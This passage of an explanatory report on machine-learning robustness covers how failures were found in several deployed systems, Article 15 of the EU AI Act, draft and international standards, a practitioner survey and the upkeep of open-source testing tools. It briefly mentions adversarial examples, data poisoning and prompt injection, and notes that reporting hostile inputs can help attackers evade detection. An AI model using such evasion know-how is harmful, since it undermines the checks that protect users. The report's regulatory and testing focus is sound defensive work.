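| Case | What revealed the problem | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Thai eye clinics | Researchers' visits and interviews with nurses | Wrong results on accepted pictures |
| Pneumonia classifiers | An audit with another hospital's X-rays | Cues that all three hospital systems share |
| Claude | Users' complaints, then an internal investigation | Slightly worse answers |
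| Kimi models | Users' benchmark scores, then comparisons between hosts | Faults that also affect the official service |
| Phishing detector | The detector's uncertainty scores and human review | Attacks that make it confidently wrong |

Monitoring software gave a warning only in the phishing case, where it flagged uncertain inputs rather than confirmed failures. In the Claude and Kimi cases, outsiders noticed the problem first. A nurse knows at once when a system rejects a picture, and anyone can see Thai characters in an English answer. But a patient whom a classifier wrongly labels healthy has no reason to complain, so visible failures are probably overrepresented in these reports.

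Companies also don't publish every failure they find. Anthropic notes that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail, and a company with fewer complaints might have repaired the same faults without telling anyone. Successful attackers have reason to keep quiet, and their victims may not know that a model was involved. The small number of adversarial cases in a public database is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The phishing study is better evidence because it started from a complete one-month log of the inputs for which one company's detector gave uncertain results, but it covers only that company, that month and the attacks that produced such results.

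## Standards, law and the habits of practitioners

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will make robustness a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. The Act covers changed conditions, faults and attacks, but the technical standards that should explain how to test systems against them are mostly unfinished.

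### Article 15 of the AI Act

Paragraph 1 of the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their lifecycle.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. The permitted means include backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity matter and lists poisoned training data and adversarial examples among them.

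Intent determines which paragraph applies. Paragraph 4 covers a dark photograph from a busy clinic, while paragraph 5 covers a photograph that someone altered to fool the classifier. In hardware, a bit flip caused by radiation is likewise a fault, while one caused by Rowhammer is an attack.

Neither paragraph mentions compression, number formats or the software that runs a model. Compression is hard to place under paragraph 4 because it is a deliberate change, although the wrong answers it causes might count as errors. Paragraph 1 covers compression better because it applies to the whole system, including whichever build is running.

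Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. On a natural reading, that figure has to describe the build customers receive, so a company that tested at full precision and ships a 4-bit build should measure accuracy again. The paragraph does not require the same for robustness. For the hypothetical classifier that lost one point of accuracy on ordinary images and six on shifted ones, the instructions could give the first result and leave out the second.

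If a company builds a hiring system on an open model that another firm hosts, and the host switches to a lower-precision build, the system may stop performing consistently even though the company changed nothing. The company therefore has a reason under Article 15(1) to keep testing the hosted model. When a customer compresses a system after buying it, who has to retest it depends on the Act's separate rules about modified systems, not on Article 15.

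### Later dates and missing standards

Article 15 does not apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, six days before the rules were due to apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

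Late standards were one reason for the postponement. A system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers, so companies have a strong incentive to follow one. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for these standards, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft could skip the final vote if the consultation on it went well, though comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard, on quality management.

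The standard for attacks is further along than the one for robustness. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft supporting paragraph 5, went out for consultation in May 2026. It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, how much the attacker knows and acceptance criteria. Its definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation" but sets no norm or budget. It defines prompt injection separately, which suits language models. According to the draft, no measure guarantees protection against every attack.

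The project relevant to paragraph 4 is the *AI trustworthiness framework* at DIN, the German standards body. It began in May 2025 as a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, but the plan had changed by July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists parts of the framework on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on robustness. DIN gives August 4, 2026 as the start date of a separate project on robustness. Companies therefore have much less guidance for paragraph 4 than for paragraph 5.

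General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

### The case for context-specific tests

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, object that Article 15 sets general aims without metrics or thresholds. They build on Freiesleben and Grote's account of robustness and ask which aspect of a system's performance has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand. The answers depend on the use case, the data and the type of model.

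Two groups of researchers compared a medical classifier's AUC before and after changing the test conditions, but they measured different kinds of robustness. One group used six kinds of adversarial attack on a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue images. The other trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States.

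The example is good evidence that "robust" can mean different things for similar systems, but weaker evidence that they need different tests, because it shows only what each group chose to measure. The kidney classifier's test images came from a different source than its training images, so natural shift matters for it too.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms and principles, and more detailed standards for each field that would list the changes its systems are likely to encounter. A public repository would collect recommended tests and benchmarks, and companies could propose new ones without waiting for a revised standard.

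The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general requirements, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues reply that the Commission itself asked the standards bodies for a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose. Their plan would create more work for bodies that are already late, although a repository could be useful before the detailed standards are ready. The lists of likely changes are probably the most important part, because without them a company that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones.

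Their framework covers only changes to a model's input, whereas paragraph 4 also covers faults inside the system.

### ISO/IEC and NIST

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), surveys existing methods. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No model can do this, so testers still have to decide which circumstances to consider. The definition is broad enough to include compressed models and faulty chips.

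The report divides methods into three groups. The examples in the table come from earlier sections.

| Method | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measures how far performance drops from a reference on unaltered data | ImageNet-C |
| Formal | Proves a property mathematically, under restrictive assumptions | Certificates for small image classifiers |
| Empirical | Relies on experiments, observation and expert judgement | Visits to the Thai eye clinics |

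Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. Part 3, which is still a draft, presents statistical methods as a complement to formal ones because they can explore a wider range of conditions. This matches the evidence that certificates cover only small changes around each input. The series covers only neural networks, while Article 15 applies to all high-risk AI systems.

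The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only adversarial machine learning. It classifies attacks by when they happen in a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This gives testers a shared vocabulary for describing an attacker, which Gilmer and colleagues had found missing from much research. The taxonomy does not cover failures without an attacker, such as those caused by fog, worn-out chips or model compression. It is therefore more useful than the ISO/IEC series for specifying an attacker, but less useful for choosing a method.

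### What practitioners report

In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build or manage software with machine learning components. They recruited through LinkedIn, Reddit, mailing lists and personal contacts. Of 85 people who agreed to take part, 33 finished the survey and 30 had relevant experience.

Respondents chose their five main problems with models in use from a list. Nineteen chose silent failure, where a model gives a wrong answer without warning, 17 chose data unlike the training data, and only nine chose adversarial attacks. The sample is too small and informal to show how common each concern is among engineers generally, but the order fits the phishing study, where natural shift caused far more uncertain cases than evasion did. A new camera, an attacker or a faulty chip can each cause silent failure,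 so it doesn't belong to just one notion of robustness.

The list had no option for compression, hardware faults or missed deadlines, so the survey can't show whether respondents worry about these problems. In a separate question about building models into software, 19 respondents chose model versioning as a main difficulty. Some of them may have been thinking of different builds of one model, but the survey had no question about this.

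More respondents learned of problems from users (19) than from monitoring tools (16). Users also reported the problems with Claude and the Kimi models. When asked what to do if a model starts to behave abnormally, 21 respondents chose retraining, and one wrote in that they would undo the recent change if possible. Retraining makes sense when the world has changed, but it would not have fixed Anthropic's problem, which was in the servers rather than the models.

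Abdelkader and colleagues also sought feedback on their own product design, a set of checks that surrounds a model and returns an error code when an input looks unfamiliar or hostile. Twenty-four respondents considered the check for unfamiliar inputs effective, and 20 considered the check for attacks effective. They were judging an illustrated example, so these figures show only that the idea appeals to them. Some respondents warned that telling users an input looks hostile would help attackers learn how to avoid detection.

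### Who maintains the testing tools

Owotogbe and colleagues studied how well developers maintain open-source tools for testing robustness. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, then searched GitHub with 43 terms and kept 17 of the 334 further candidates they found. They counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before January 21, 2026.

By that rule, five of the 28 tools were active and 22 were inactive. The owners had archived the remaining one. The median tool became inactive about 3.4 years after its first change, including the 180-day wait. Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was active. CleverHans had the most GitHub stars, over 6,400, but was inactive.

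An inactive tool can still work. AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard attack, was among the inactive tools, and its developers last changed it in 2023. The lack of changes is partly an advantage for a leaderboard, because scores from different years come from the same attack. It is a bigger problem for a company that needs to test against newer attacks, or whose models depend on newer software that the tool may not support.

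Most of the tools deal only with adversarial robustness. Evasion attacks make up 89% of the attacks they support, and only three tools are for large language models. The search probably exaggerates this imbalance, since many of its terms concerned attacks and its vocabulary came from the first 11 tools. It could easily have missed a program that adds fog to photographs, for example. None of the four groups of search terms concerned compression or hardware faults, so the study can't show how many tools exist for those.

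### Requirements, tests and shipped builds

| | Article 15 | European standard | Survey respondents who chose it | Open-source tools studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural robustness | Paragraph 4 | Project began in August 2026 | 17 of 30 | A minority |
| Adversarial robustness | Paragraph 5 | Draft in consultation since May 2026 | 9 of 30 | Most of the 28 |
| Resource-constrained robustness | Paragraph 4 for faults; no mention of compression | No separate standard among those listed | Not an option | Not a search category |

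Respondents worried more about unfamiliar data than about attacks, yet most of the tools address attacks, and the standard for attacks is more advanced. This doesn't prove that companies neglect natural shift, because they can test for it by collecting new data, without special tools, and their own test data may be more relevant than any public benchmark.

Neither the survey nor the tool study covered whether companies test the same build they ship, which matters because quantized builds can behave differently from the original models. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that companies keep an inventory of each AI system's components and record the exact version of any tool they used to test it. If the inventory also recorded the tested build's number format, software and hardware, an auditor could check whether that build matches the one in use.
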